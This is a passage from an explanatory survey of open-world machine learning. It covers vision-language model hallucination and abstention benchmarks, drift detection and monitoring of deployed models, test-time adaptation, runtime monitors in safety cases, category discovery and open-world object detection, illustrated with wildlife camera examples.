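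*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests models with false-premise questions, such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of a visible one. A model passes if it rejects the premise or states that the object is not there. Two Qwen3-VL models passed 81.4% and 88.4% of the questions with plain false premises. Both passed 58.1% of the questions whose premises were meant to induce hallucinations more strongly. All three figures are consistent with a test of 43 questions, so the sample may be small and the gap between the two models may mean little.

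Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an expected part from each of 118 pictures, such as the engines of an airplane. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original pictures, the models reported the part as visible at least 93% of the time. On the edited pictures, the rate of correct "not visible" answers ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and four of the ten models were right less than half the time.

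The errors were hard to correct. Guo and colleagues told the models that an object detector had looked for the part and found nothing. Accuracy was between 57.6% and 72.9% when the models received this report before answering. When they received it afterwards and could revise their answer, only two scored above 75%, and the best reached 82.2%. Tools for cropping and adjusting the pictures changed accuracy by about 4 points at most, and more reasoning did not help GPT-5.2.

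Guo and colleagues interpret this as a deeply embedded expectation that the part is there. However, some distrust of the detector would be reasonable, because the two real object detectors they tested often missed parts in the original pictures. A report that a detector found nothing is therefore weak evidence that the part is missing. The pictures are deliberately implausible, and the researchers describe the collection as a diagnostic testbed that is too small to rank models. Newer models are already in use. Still, the test shows that free text offers little protection when a question concerns something the model strongly expects to see.

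Models can also fail to abstain when the picture lacks the information they need. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) altered existing questions in 22 ways to produce MM-AQA, a test with 2,079 samples. With standard prompts, three frontier models answered nearly all the unanswerable questions. A strongly worded instruction to abstain raised the abstention rate from 1% to 41%. In one part of the test, models abstained on 78.5% of questions whose wording no longer made sense, but on only 26.2% of those with missing visual information.

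The paper concludes that the models have signals of uncertainty but suppress them. The jump to 41% is consistent with this, but a stronger instruction could also make a model abstain more on everything. To tell these apart, developers need to count the correct answers that the model loses by abstaining. For the rangers, a model that replies "I cannot tell" to every difficult picture would avoid misnaming badgers but would also fail to identify many deer.

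*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* presents a method that limits how many correct answers are lost when the system abstains. A simple linear classifier uses the language model's scores for every possible first word of the answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above", which must already be among the options. Developers choose the highest threshold that keeps the number of correct answers lost on held-out pictures within a set limit, which can be zero.

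As with the detectors discussed earlier, deer could score lower in winter, and a threshold chosen in summer might then reject more correct answers than the limit allows.

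## How can drift be noticed and corrected after deployment?

A threshold that works in summer may fail in January, so someone has to keep checking a system after deployment. The rangers could check whether a single picture is unusual, whether this month's pictures as a group differ from last summer's, or whether the classifier is making more mistakes. One badger among 5,000 pictures is unusual but barely changes the group or the accuracy. A few more pictures taken at dusk change the group even though none is unusual. If the reserve decides that fallow deer should no longer count as "deer", the classifier makes more mistakes even though the pictures look the same.

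The scores for single inputs described earlier can flag the badger. Changes in a batch and falls in accuracy need other methods.

### Testing a batch

A two-sample test calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets of data came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

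Pictures have too many pixels for such tests to work well directly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of first reducing each picture to a few numbers. The best overall was to use the softmax probabilities of the classifier already in use. For each class, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the old and new values of that probability. Its statistic is

Z = largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all z,

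where F(z) is the share of pictures with a value of at most z. If 20% of summer pictures and 35% of January pictures have a fox probability of at most 0.1, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, Z is 0.15. Ten classes mean ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005 in at least one of them.

The table shows how often four tests detected simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, by the number of new images. Changes that simulated these shifts included adding noise, rotating images and removing part of a class.

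| What the test compares | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's chosen labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. Using the classifier's probabilities for 1,000 pictures, the test detected large rotations, displacements and zooms 97% of the time, the loss of part of a class 40% of the time and faint noise 10% of the time. It also detected 84% of shifts that altered every picture but only 54% of those that altered a tenth of the pictures. A detector that scores each picture separately is therefore better suited to finding a few badgers in a large batch.

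Reducing pictures to a few numbers can hide a shift completely. If the model gives badgers the same probabilities as foxes, a test on those probabilities cannot detect badgers replacing some of the foxes. The tests also assume independent samples, but 20 pictures of one deer from the same camera are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlated streams for future work. In 2025, Tamang and colleagues still described best practice for high-dimensional data as unsettled.

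### Significant changes that do no harm

A difference with a small p-value is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small and harmless. Suppose that 30% of 100,000 reference pictures and 31% of 100,000 new ones were taken at night. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the one-point rise is almost five standard errors and has a p-value of about one in a million. Yet if the classifier is 95% accurate both by day and by night, the rise does not change its accuracy. With 1,000 pictures in each set, the same rise would have a p-value of about 0.6 and would not trigger an alarm.

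Rabanser and colleagues found a real shift in MNIST, whose training and test digits are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and the test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This difference did not harm the classifier. A shift in COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, did not harm the classifier either, though the old pictures showed one half of the viewing angles and the new ones showed the other half.

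*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same objection to testing each input feature separately. Such tests don't take the model into account, so they can be too sensitive to changes that don't affect its performance.

Harm can also occur with little or no visible change in the inputs, since pure concept drift leaves unlabelled inputs unchanged. When the inputs do change, the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that losing a whole group of data columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one important feature may do serious damage.

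A few labels can help distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, then checked the deployed model's accuracy on the pictures it most confidently called new. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures in the sample. Because these were the most changed pictures, the model's accuracy on them may be lower than its accuracy on the whole sample. The method would also miss a change in the labelling rule that affected all kinds of pictures equally.

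### Monitoring errors when labels arrive

Labels let developers measure accuracy directly, but they can arrive long after the prediction. A bank may learn of fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, and of a loan default months after it approved the loan. If labels take 90 days to arrive, developers can't measure a fall in accuracy on 1 January until about 1 April.

The Drift Detection Method, a classic error-rate detector, updates the running error rate and its standard error after each label. It records both values when their sum is lowest, and raises an alarm when the current sum exceeds the recorded error rate plus three times the recorded standard error. For example, if the sum was lowest after 1,000 labels, with a 5% error rate, the standard error was about 0.7 percentage points and the alarm is raised when the current sum exceeds about 7.1%. Because the method checks after every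 label, chance fluctuations have many opportunities to cause a false alarm.

A 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of use. It calculates a lower bound on the average error since deployment that holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a set tolerance.

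Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels this takes. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. In the simplest version,

estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − synthetic error) on labelled inputs,

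where the synthetic error is the share of inputs on which the deployed model disagrees with the second one. Suppose that the two models disagree on 12% of 1,000 unlabelled pictures. On 100 labelled pictures, they disagree on 11%, while the deployed model is wrong on 15%. The estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however poor that model is. A good second model also makes the estimate less noisy, which allows an earlier alarm.

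One test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures and gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each time step. The true running error passed the limit at step 600. The method with synthetic labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version with only real labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. Synthetic labels thus shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first case and an eighth in the second. Both results used a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

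The guarantee holds for any kind of drift, but only if the labelled inputs are drawn at random from the same period as the unlabelled ones. If the rangers label only the clearest pictures, the correction is wrong. The running average is also slow to reflect a sudden change. If the error is 5% for 600 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 200 days to reach 10%, even when every true label is known. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration, while other methods track the current error.

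### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating a model's performance from unlabelled inputs requires an assumption in place of the missing labels. Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) has not changed and that the old data cover the new. Averaging a classifier's confidence assumes that it still matches the classifier's accuracy. Using optimal transport to pair each new input with an old labelled one assumes that an input's recorded features have changed but its label has not.

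Leest and colleagues show how much the choice matters, using a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity falls in two scenarios. In the first, users listen less, and such users do cancel more often. In the second, a software fault called a join failure sets the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although they still listen as before. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score.

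| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the join failure makes active users' records show zero activity, importance weighting gives more weight to old users who really were inactive and often cancelled. Optimal transport makes the opposite mistake when behaviour changes, because it keeps the old outcomes for users who have become more likely to leave. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

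Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old, labelled data and measuring the model's performance on it. In their tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The method requires developers to have built in checks that record where a fault occurred, such as which users the software failed to match, because no one can work this out from the recorded activity alone.

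Other monitors are meant to raise an alarm only when accuracy falls, without estimating the accuracy itself. D3M, a three-step method from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), does this using disagreement between plausible versions of the same model.

1. In training, it learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer, from which it can sample many alternative sets of predictions.
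2. Before deployment, it draws many batches of held-out data from the original distribution. For each batch, it records the largest share of inputs on which any sampled set of predictions disagrees with the model's average prediction.
3. In use, it calculates the same figure for a new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is unusually high.

If 95% of the held-out batches had a maximum disagreement below 8% and January's batch has 13%, D3M raises an alarm. This cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% when nothing has changed. Snow that leaves the predictions stable should not trigger an alarm, even if a two-sample test would easily detect it.

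Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on images and hospital records. They report that it raised few false alarms on harmless shifts and was competitive with other methods at detecting harmful ones. Their proof that it detects harmful shifts requires assumptions about the shift and the true labels. If all the plausible versions of the model make the same mistake, such as calling a badger a fox, they disagree little, so D3M can miss it. D3M is therefore better used to decide when to collect labels than to replace them.

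### When to retrain

Before retraining, developers need to know whether the world or the data pipeline has changed. Leest and colleagues note that a changed population may require retraining or recalibration, while a pipeline fault needs to be repaired. Retraining on the users wrongly recorded as inactive would teach the model to give inactivity little weight, and its predictions would be wrong again once someone repaired the fault.

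Developers can retrain on a schedule or when a monitor raises an alarm. The drift matrices of Holzinger and Colletti imitate periodic retraining, and in the invented matrix for the camera, adding the 2024 pictures raised accuracy on 2025 by 10 points. Scheduled retraining achieves this without detecting the drift, but it requires as much labelling when nothing has changed. If each monthly retraining needs 300 new labels, it uses 3,600 a year. Monitoring with one label a day and retraining once uses 665 in a year.

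The saving comes with a delay. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm came 160 steps after the error passed the limit. At one step a day, a monthly schedule would have retrained the model about five times in that period. Labelling more pictures each day would shorten the delay but reduce the saving. A schedule therefore suits steady or seasonal drift, and an alarm suits abrupt changes that are rare but large enough to detect quickly. Developers can also combine the two by retraining on a schedule, but sooner if an alarm sounds.

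Retraining doesn't always help. In the wildlife-camera tests by Jeon and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse. Even the better training method, which beat the original model by 6.4 points on average, did worse than it at a quarter of the cameras. Before replacing a model, developers should compare the old and new versions on recent labelled data that neither has trained on. They can also keep the old version as a fallback.

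### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without waiting for labels. A common form minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

entropy = −Σ p(class) log p(class), summed over the known classes.

A prediction of 60% fox and 40% deer has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% fox and 10% deer has an entropy of 0.33. For each new batch, the method slightly changes the network to lower the average entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident.

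Tent, an influential version from 2021, changes only the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal features in a standard range. For each feature, it recalculates the mean and spread from the current batch, then adjusts a scale and an offset to lower the entropy. If snow makes every picture brighter, the recalculated mean can cancel much of the effect. Lowering the entropy then moves the boundary between deer and foxes away from regions with many pictures, which helps if most of the original predictions were right. In its original tests, Tent made fewer errors than the unchanged network on ImageNet pictures with artificial noise, blur and weather effects.

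The objective rewards confident predictions, right or wrong. If the network gives a badger a 60% probability of being a fox, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to raise that figure. After a week of badgers, the network may confidently label them foxes, and a detector that relies on low confidence to reject them would stop working. The changes affect the whole network, so they can also worsen its predictions for deer and foxes. In the extreme case, a network that labels every picture "fox" with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

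Unbalanced labels cause problems even when every animal belongs to a known class. Suppose one feature is +1 for deer and −1 for foxes, with the boundary at 0. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. In a batch with only deer, the mean is +1, so subtracting it puts every deer at 0, on the boundary. Lowering the entropy may then push them to either side. A camera that photographs one herd for an hour will often produce such batches.

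Developers can reduce these risks by averaging the feature statistics over a longer period, leaving out inputs that a detector flags as unknown, and regularly returning to the original network. But detectors accept near unknowns more often than other unknowns, so some badgers will still influence the updates. A small random sample of true labels is a more reliable check than the model's confidence. The unlabelled monitor that raised no alarm in the CIFAR-10 test was developed for models that adapt during use.

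### Runtime monitors in a safety case

A self-driving car's monitor has to trigger safe action within moments. An alarm raised after 760 labels can prompt retraining, but it comes too late to prevent an imminent collision.

Developers of safety-critical systems usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument holds only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, such as certain roads and weather. Hodge and colleagues explain that a runtime detector can support the claim that the system is still operating under the conditions the safety case assumes. It can't show that the system is safe.

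A model that recognizes traffic signs can fail in three ways. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data did cover. A detector that measures only distance from the training data may catch the Chinese sign but miss the sign that the model failed to learn.

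An unfamiliar input can be harmless. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should still be able to avoid obstacles under a black one. Hodge and colleagues therefore favour detectors that ignore features irrelevant to the task. They also criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as "safe".

A safety case needs measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Testers independent of the developers should provide the evidence and show how the detector's errors affect the whole vehicle. A 99% detection rate may not be enough, because a fleet that meets 10,000 unfamiliar obstacles a day would still miss 100 of them. Missed unknowns usually matter more than false alarms, but too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

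A detector's running time is also part of the evidence for how well it works. If a detector takes half a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres before it can react. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

The alarm must trigger a response the developers have planned and tested, such as alerting a human operator or switching to a fallback with reduced performance. In one design, a separate safety controller takes over when a short-range calculation of where the vehicle could go next predicts danger. The fallback has to be safe in the situation that triggered it. Stopping may be right for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and a human operator can help only if there is time to respond.

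The system should also log the alarms, because a pattern in them may show that the safety case no longer matches real conditions. Developers may then have to retrain both the model and its detector, revise the operational design domain and repeat the verification, so each retraining costs far more than the labels and computing alone. Test-time adaptation is especially hard to fit into this process because it changes the network after testers have approved it.

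## How can a system learn the new classes it meets?

Retraining for drift leaves the list of classes unchanged. If badgers settle in the reserve, the rangers will eventually want to count them, and a system that keeps returning "unknown" can't. In Bendale and Boult's open-world recognition, the system rejects unknowns, people label them, and the system adds the new classes to its list while it stays in use.

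Their formal definition requires each scoring function that the system adds for a new class to limit open space risk, so that the system can still reject any unknown animal it meets after the badger. Ideally, they would also automate the labelling.

Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by the mean of its training features. Apart from a constant factor, the score of class i is

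1 − (distance from the input to the mean of class i) / τ,

and the algorithm returns "unknown" if no class has a score above zero. They chose the limit τ with the help of sample classes that they treated as unknown. Once a ranger has labelled enough badgers, the system averages their features and appends the new mean to its list. This takes almost no time, whereas learning the distance measure took 15 hours for the first 50 classes. In the largest test, the system knew 500 ImageNet classes and met another 500 that it did not know. Its accuracy was almost 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of a nearest-mean classifier that never rejects anything.

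### How errors pass round the loop

In the earlier example with 100 badgers among 1,000 pictures, the detector flags 40 badgers and 45 deer or foxes. The rangers have to sort these 85 pictures by hand, and the other 60 badgers stay in the records as deer or foxes.

The 40 flagged badgers are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that look least like known animals. Suppose the fox mean on one feature is 0, badgers are spread evenly from 2 to 12, and the detector flags everything above 8. The flagged badgers have a mean of 10, while all badgers have a mean of 7. A nearest-mean classifier trained on the flagged badgers puts the boundary at 5 instead of 3.5, so it misclassifies 30% of badgers as foxes, rather than 15%. Labelling a few accepted pictures as well would reduce this bias.

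The damage grows if the system also trains on its own answers, because the 60 missed badgers then become training examples of deer and foxes. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, add that when a network maps unknown inputs into the region of a known class, later training on the new class leads the network to forget the old one. If badgers and foxes share a region of feature space, moving the badgers out of it will probably move some foxes too.

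Benchmarks rarely measure these errors. Bendale and Boult used labelled ImageNet pictures to add each new class, whether or not the system had flagged any of them, so their results show how well each step works when the previous one has made no errors.

### Grouping pictures that nobody has labelled

The rangers would save time if the system first sorted the thousands of flagged pictures into groups. **Novel category discovery** uses labelled pictures of known classes to group unlabelled pictures that all come from new classes. **Generalised category discovery** allows the unlabelled pictures to come from both known and new classes, which is closer to what a camera records. He, Liu and Han (2025) point out in their survey, *Category Discovery*, that novel category discovery assumes considerable similarity between the known and new classes.

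The labels are useful because of that similarity. Without them, nothing makes an ordinary clustering algorithm group pictures by species rather than by time of day. Labelled pictures of foxes show that light and pose can vary within a species, and labelled pictures of deer show which differences separate one species from another. Some early methods trained a network on labelled pictures to predict whether two pictures show the same class, then applied it to the unlabelled ones.

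SimGCD, a 2023 method on which many later ones build, starts from a pretrained image network. It has one output for each known class and one for each new class that it is meant to find. Each output has a prototype, a vector that the network compares with a picture's features. Training combines four objectives:

- **Known labels.** Labelled deer and foxes train their own outputs in the usual way.
- **Agreement between versions.** The network sees two altered versions of every picture, such as different crops. It sharpens its prediction for one and uses the result as the target for the other. Halving the softmax temperature, for example, turns 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. Over many steps, this commits each picture to one output.
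- **Spread.** A penalty applies if the average prediction falls on only a few outputs. Without it, the network could achieve perfect agreement by putting every unlabelled picture in the same group.
- **Feature similarity.** Contrastive training pulls together the features of two versions of one picture, and of labelled pictures of the same class, and pushes others apart.

After training, one of the new outputs may contain mostly badgers, but it has no name until a person looks at the pictures.

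Only the known classes have labels, so networks of this kind tend to assign new animals to old classes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, add two losses to counter this. One makes the total probability on the old outputs match the estimated share of old classes among the unlabelled pictures:

loss = −p_old log q_old − p_new log q_new,

where p is the estimated share and q the average probability that the network assigns. If 60% of the pictures show old classes but the network puts 90% of its probability there, the loss is 0.98, against 0.67 for a perfect match. The other loss pushes the prototypes of new classes towards right angles with each other, so that two new species are less likely to end up in one group.

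### Scoring the groups

The new outputs have no names, so researchers must decide which true class each one stands for. They usually apply the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching between outputs and classes that classifies the most pictures correctly. Most studies rename every output this way, including those trained on labels.

Wang and colleagues give an invented example of how this can go wrong, retold here with animals in place of their abstract classes. The "fox" output receives 7 foxes and 46 badgers, and a new output receives 44 foxes and 5 badgers. If the fox output keeps its name and the new output counts as "badger", 12 of the 102 pictures are correct. The algorithm instead renames the fox output "badger" and the new output "fox", and reports 90 correct, although a ranger using the system would still see "fox" on 46 badgers.

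As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose fixing the names of the old outputs and matching only the new ones. The table gives accuracies for SimGCD with CLIP's image encoder. The last two columns show results with the added losses and fixed names.

| Dataset | Old classes, fixed names | New classes, all outputs renamed | New classes, fixed names | Old, with added losses | New, with added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
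| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 85.3% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 85.1% | 43.4% |
| Bird species | 76.1% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 70.5% |
| Car models | 89.0% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 84.3% | 71.8% |
| Aircraft types | 59.5% | 53.6% | 53.4% | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Herbarium plants | 77.3% | 38.3% | 12.6% | 57.9% | 43.6% |

On CIFAR-10, where the classes are as different as ships and frogs, both scoring methods give 98.1% accuracy on the new classes. On the plants, renaming inflated new-class accuracy by 25.6 points, and this configuration fell from second of seven to last when the names were held fixed. Published rankings on fine-grained data are therefore doubtful unless the researchers kept the old names.

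The added losses help most on the plants, where overall accuracy rises from 35.3% to 48.6%, although accuracy on the old species falls by 19 points. The 48.6% figure relies on the true share of old-class pictures that have labels, which a real user may not know. With an estimated share, overall accuracy is 46.0% and new-class accuracy is 32.7%.

The test conditions are also favourable in two ways that do not hold for a camera that has just photographed its first three badgers. In most of these datasets, about half of the classes are new, and accuracy is measured on the same unlabelled pictures that the network trained on.

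### How many classes, and which ones?

SimGCD must be given the number of outputs to create. A common way to estimate this number is to run a clustering algorithm with different numbers of groups and keep the one that best reproduces the known labels. With CLIP features, this gave 112 new bird species instead of the actual 100, and 136 new car models instead of 98.

Overestimating the number of classes did not lower the scores in these cases. With the estimated numbers, SimGCD's accuracy on new classes was 67.2% for birds and 65.4% for cars, slightly higher than with the true numbers. But the surplus groups make more work for the user, who has to look through 136 groups and work out which are fragments of the same car model. The estimate also relies on having enough known classes to calibrate it. With only two known species, deer and fox, there is little to indicate how finely to divide everything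 else.

Other methods split and merge groups during training, or treat pictures as a network of neighbours and look for communities in it. In *CoGe-GCD*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead change the features, describing each picture with a small vocabulary of shared visual parts before grouping the pictures. Their theory is that a new class is often a new combination of familiar parts. They report higher accuracy and better estimates of the number of unknown classes.

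Sometimes there is no single correct number of classes, because people can group the same pictures in several valid ways. The rangers' pictures could be grouped by species, sex, age or time of day. Researchers built the Clevr-4 dataset to study this problem, using computer-generated scenes that can be sorted by the objects' shape, colour, texture or number. According to He and colleagues, the dataset revealed biases in large pretrained models.

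In principle, the labels show which grouping the user wants. If the known classes are "stag", "hind", "dog fox" and "vixen", the system should separate male from female badgers, but if they are "deer" and "fox", it should keep all badgers together. However, a small set of labels may fit more than one grouping. If every labelled deer was photographed by day and every labelled fox at night, the labels are as consistent with time of day as with species, and the system might put daytime badgers with the deer. Labelled pictures of both species at both times would show which grouping is intended. Labels help less if the pretrained network hardly records the relevant property.

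### Why new classes damage old ones

Once the badgers have labels, the simplest approach is to continue training the network on them. This often causes **catastrophic forgetting**, a sharp loss of accuracy on the classes the network learned earlier.

This happens because the loss measures errors only on the current batch. Training on a batch of badger pictures raises the badger logit and lowers the others, and if the batch contains no deer or foxes, mistakes on them don't add to the loss. Suppose a fox picture has logits of 5 for "fox" and 1 for "badger". If training adds 5 to the badger logit of every picture, the badgers all get the right label, but the fox now scores 6 for "badger" and gets the wrong one. Training also changes the shared features, so the weights that recognised foxes receive different inputs from the ones they were fitted to.

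**Replay** mixes stored examples of the old classes into the new training data, which restores the missing penalty. It needs storage and permission to keep the pictures, and a small sample may not represent the whole class. Some methods generate artificial features for the old classes instead. Distillation, a related technique, penalises the new network when its features or outputs differ from the old network's.

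**Frozen features** prevent the problem because developers leave the network unchanged and fit only the weights of the new class. The scores for deer and fox then cannot change, but the network also cannot learn to detect stripes if it did not already. This limitation is less serious with large pretrained networks.

**Prototypes** work well with frozen features. Nearest Non-Outlier is an early example, in which adding a badger mean doesn't move the fox mean. Accuracy can still fall, because a fox whose features lie closer to the badger mean than to the fox mean is now mislabelled. In Bendale and Boult's tests, accuracy on known classes declined as the number of known classes grew, even though the old means never changed. This loss comes from competition between classes, so replay would not remove it.

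In continual category discovery, a system has to find new classes in one unlabelled batch after another without forgetting the classes it has already learned. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tests a method over five stages and measures forgetting and discovery separately. It reports overall improvements of 1.3% to 1.7% on three image datasets.

### Open-world object detection

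An open-world object detector must find objects of unseen classes as well as avoid giving them known labels. Ordinary training makes this harder because if a picture contains a badger but only the deer has a labelled box, the detector learns to treat the badger as background. *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Joseph and colleagues with first formulating the problem in 2021. The detector must box known objects, box other objects as "unknown", and learn new classes when people label them. The standard tests introduce the 80 classes of COCO in four stages of 20.

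Researchers measure unknown recall and mean average precision (mAP). Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown, and mAP summarises how accurately it finds and names known objects. On one such test, the 2021 detector ORE had an unknown recall of 4.9% at the first stage and an mAP of 25.3 after all four stages. The 2024 detector EO-OWOD reached 24.6% and 37.9.

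Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, reached 73.5% and 50.6 by building on YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector. They keep the detector frozen and use the text vector of each class name only as a starting point, which they then adjust with labelled boxes. When new classes arrive, they freeze the old vectors and train new ones. They also add a vector for "unknown":

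unknown = vector for "object" − α × average direction of the known classes.

The subtraction makes the general word "object" match less strongly with things that already have a class. A separate module for each class checks whether a region that matches the class name, such as "fox", also resembles the foxes in the training data. If it does not, the module marks the region as unknown.

They also tested the method on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. The detectors first learned types of vehicle, then pedestrians and other road users in two further stages. The table shows the effect of the second stage.

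| Method | Vehicles before (mAP) | Vehicles after (mAP) | Newly added classes (mAP) | Unknown recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROB, no replay | 25.1 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 2.4% |
| PROB, with replay | 25.1 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 2.8% |
| EO-OWOD, no replay | 22.4 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0% |
| EO-OWOD, with replay | 22.4 | 27.0 | 13.5 | 0.8% |
| YOLO-World, names only | 21.8 | 21.8 | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| Frozen detector, trained vectors | 28.1 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 40.8% |

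Without replay, both older detectors completely lost the ability to detect the vehicles. Replaying a tenth of the earlier data restored this ability, and freezing the detector avoided almost all of the loss without storing any pictures.

The high unknown recall needs more caution. Recall does not count false alarms, so a detector can label shadows as unknown objects without lowering its score. The "unknown" COCO objects are also everyday things that may well have appeared in YOLO-World's pretraining data. Driving scenes are a better test, because the detector's low scores with names alone suggest that these scenes differ from its pretraining data. Even there, it missed more than half of the unknown objects, and an mAP of 28 on known vehicles is low for a safety-critical system. As in Bendale and Boult's tests, the labels for new classes come from the dataset, regardless of which objects the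 detector had found.

### When a new name is enough

With an open-vocabulary model, the rangers could skip the loop and add "badger" to the query set. This takes seconds and needs no labelled pictures. It also leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot cause forgetting, but a larger query set gives the model more wrong names to choose from.

In the YOLO-World results, class names alone worked almost as well as trained vectors for common objects in ordinary photographs, but much less well for driving scenes. On the COCO test, names alone gave an mAP of 48.7 for all 80 classes, against 50.6 for Li and colleagues' trained vectors, so labelling thousands of boxes would have gained about two points. In the driving scenes, names alone gave 13.4 at the end of the last stage, against 24.2 for trained vectors. For the classes added in that stage, the figures were 9.3 and 25.3.

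Names fail there, probably in part because the pictures differ from those in pretraining and because the dataset separates classes that short names may not distinguish, such as rigid and "bendy" buses. Labelled examples show which objects the user includes in each class, but they can be scarce. nuScenes has 8,361 boxes for rigid buses and only 265 for bendy ones.

For badgers at an ordinary daytime camera, a sensible first step is to add the name and check the model's answers on a few dozen labelled pictures. If the check goes badly, as it might with a thermal camera, the rangers can use labelled pictures to train a vector or prototype on frozen features. For the forestry robot that went on sale after the model's training, they need either a description that happens to work or labelled pictures. If nobody in the reserve can identify an insect, the rangers have no name to add, but category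 discovery can at least gather its pictures into one group to send to a specialist.

All of these options require someone to notice first that a class is missing, so the rangers still need a detector for unknowns or a habit of checking a random sample of the pictures.
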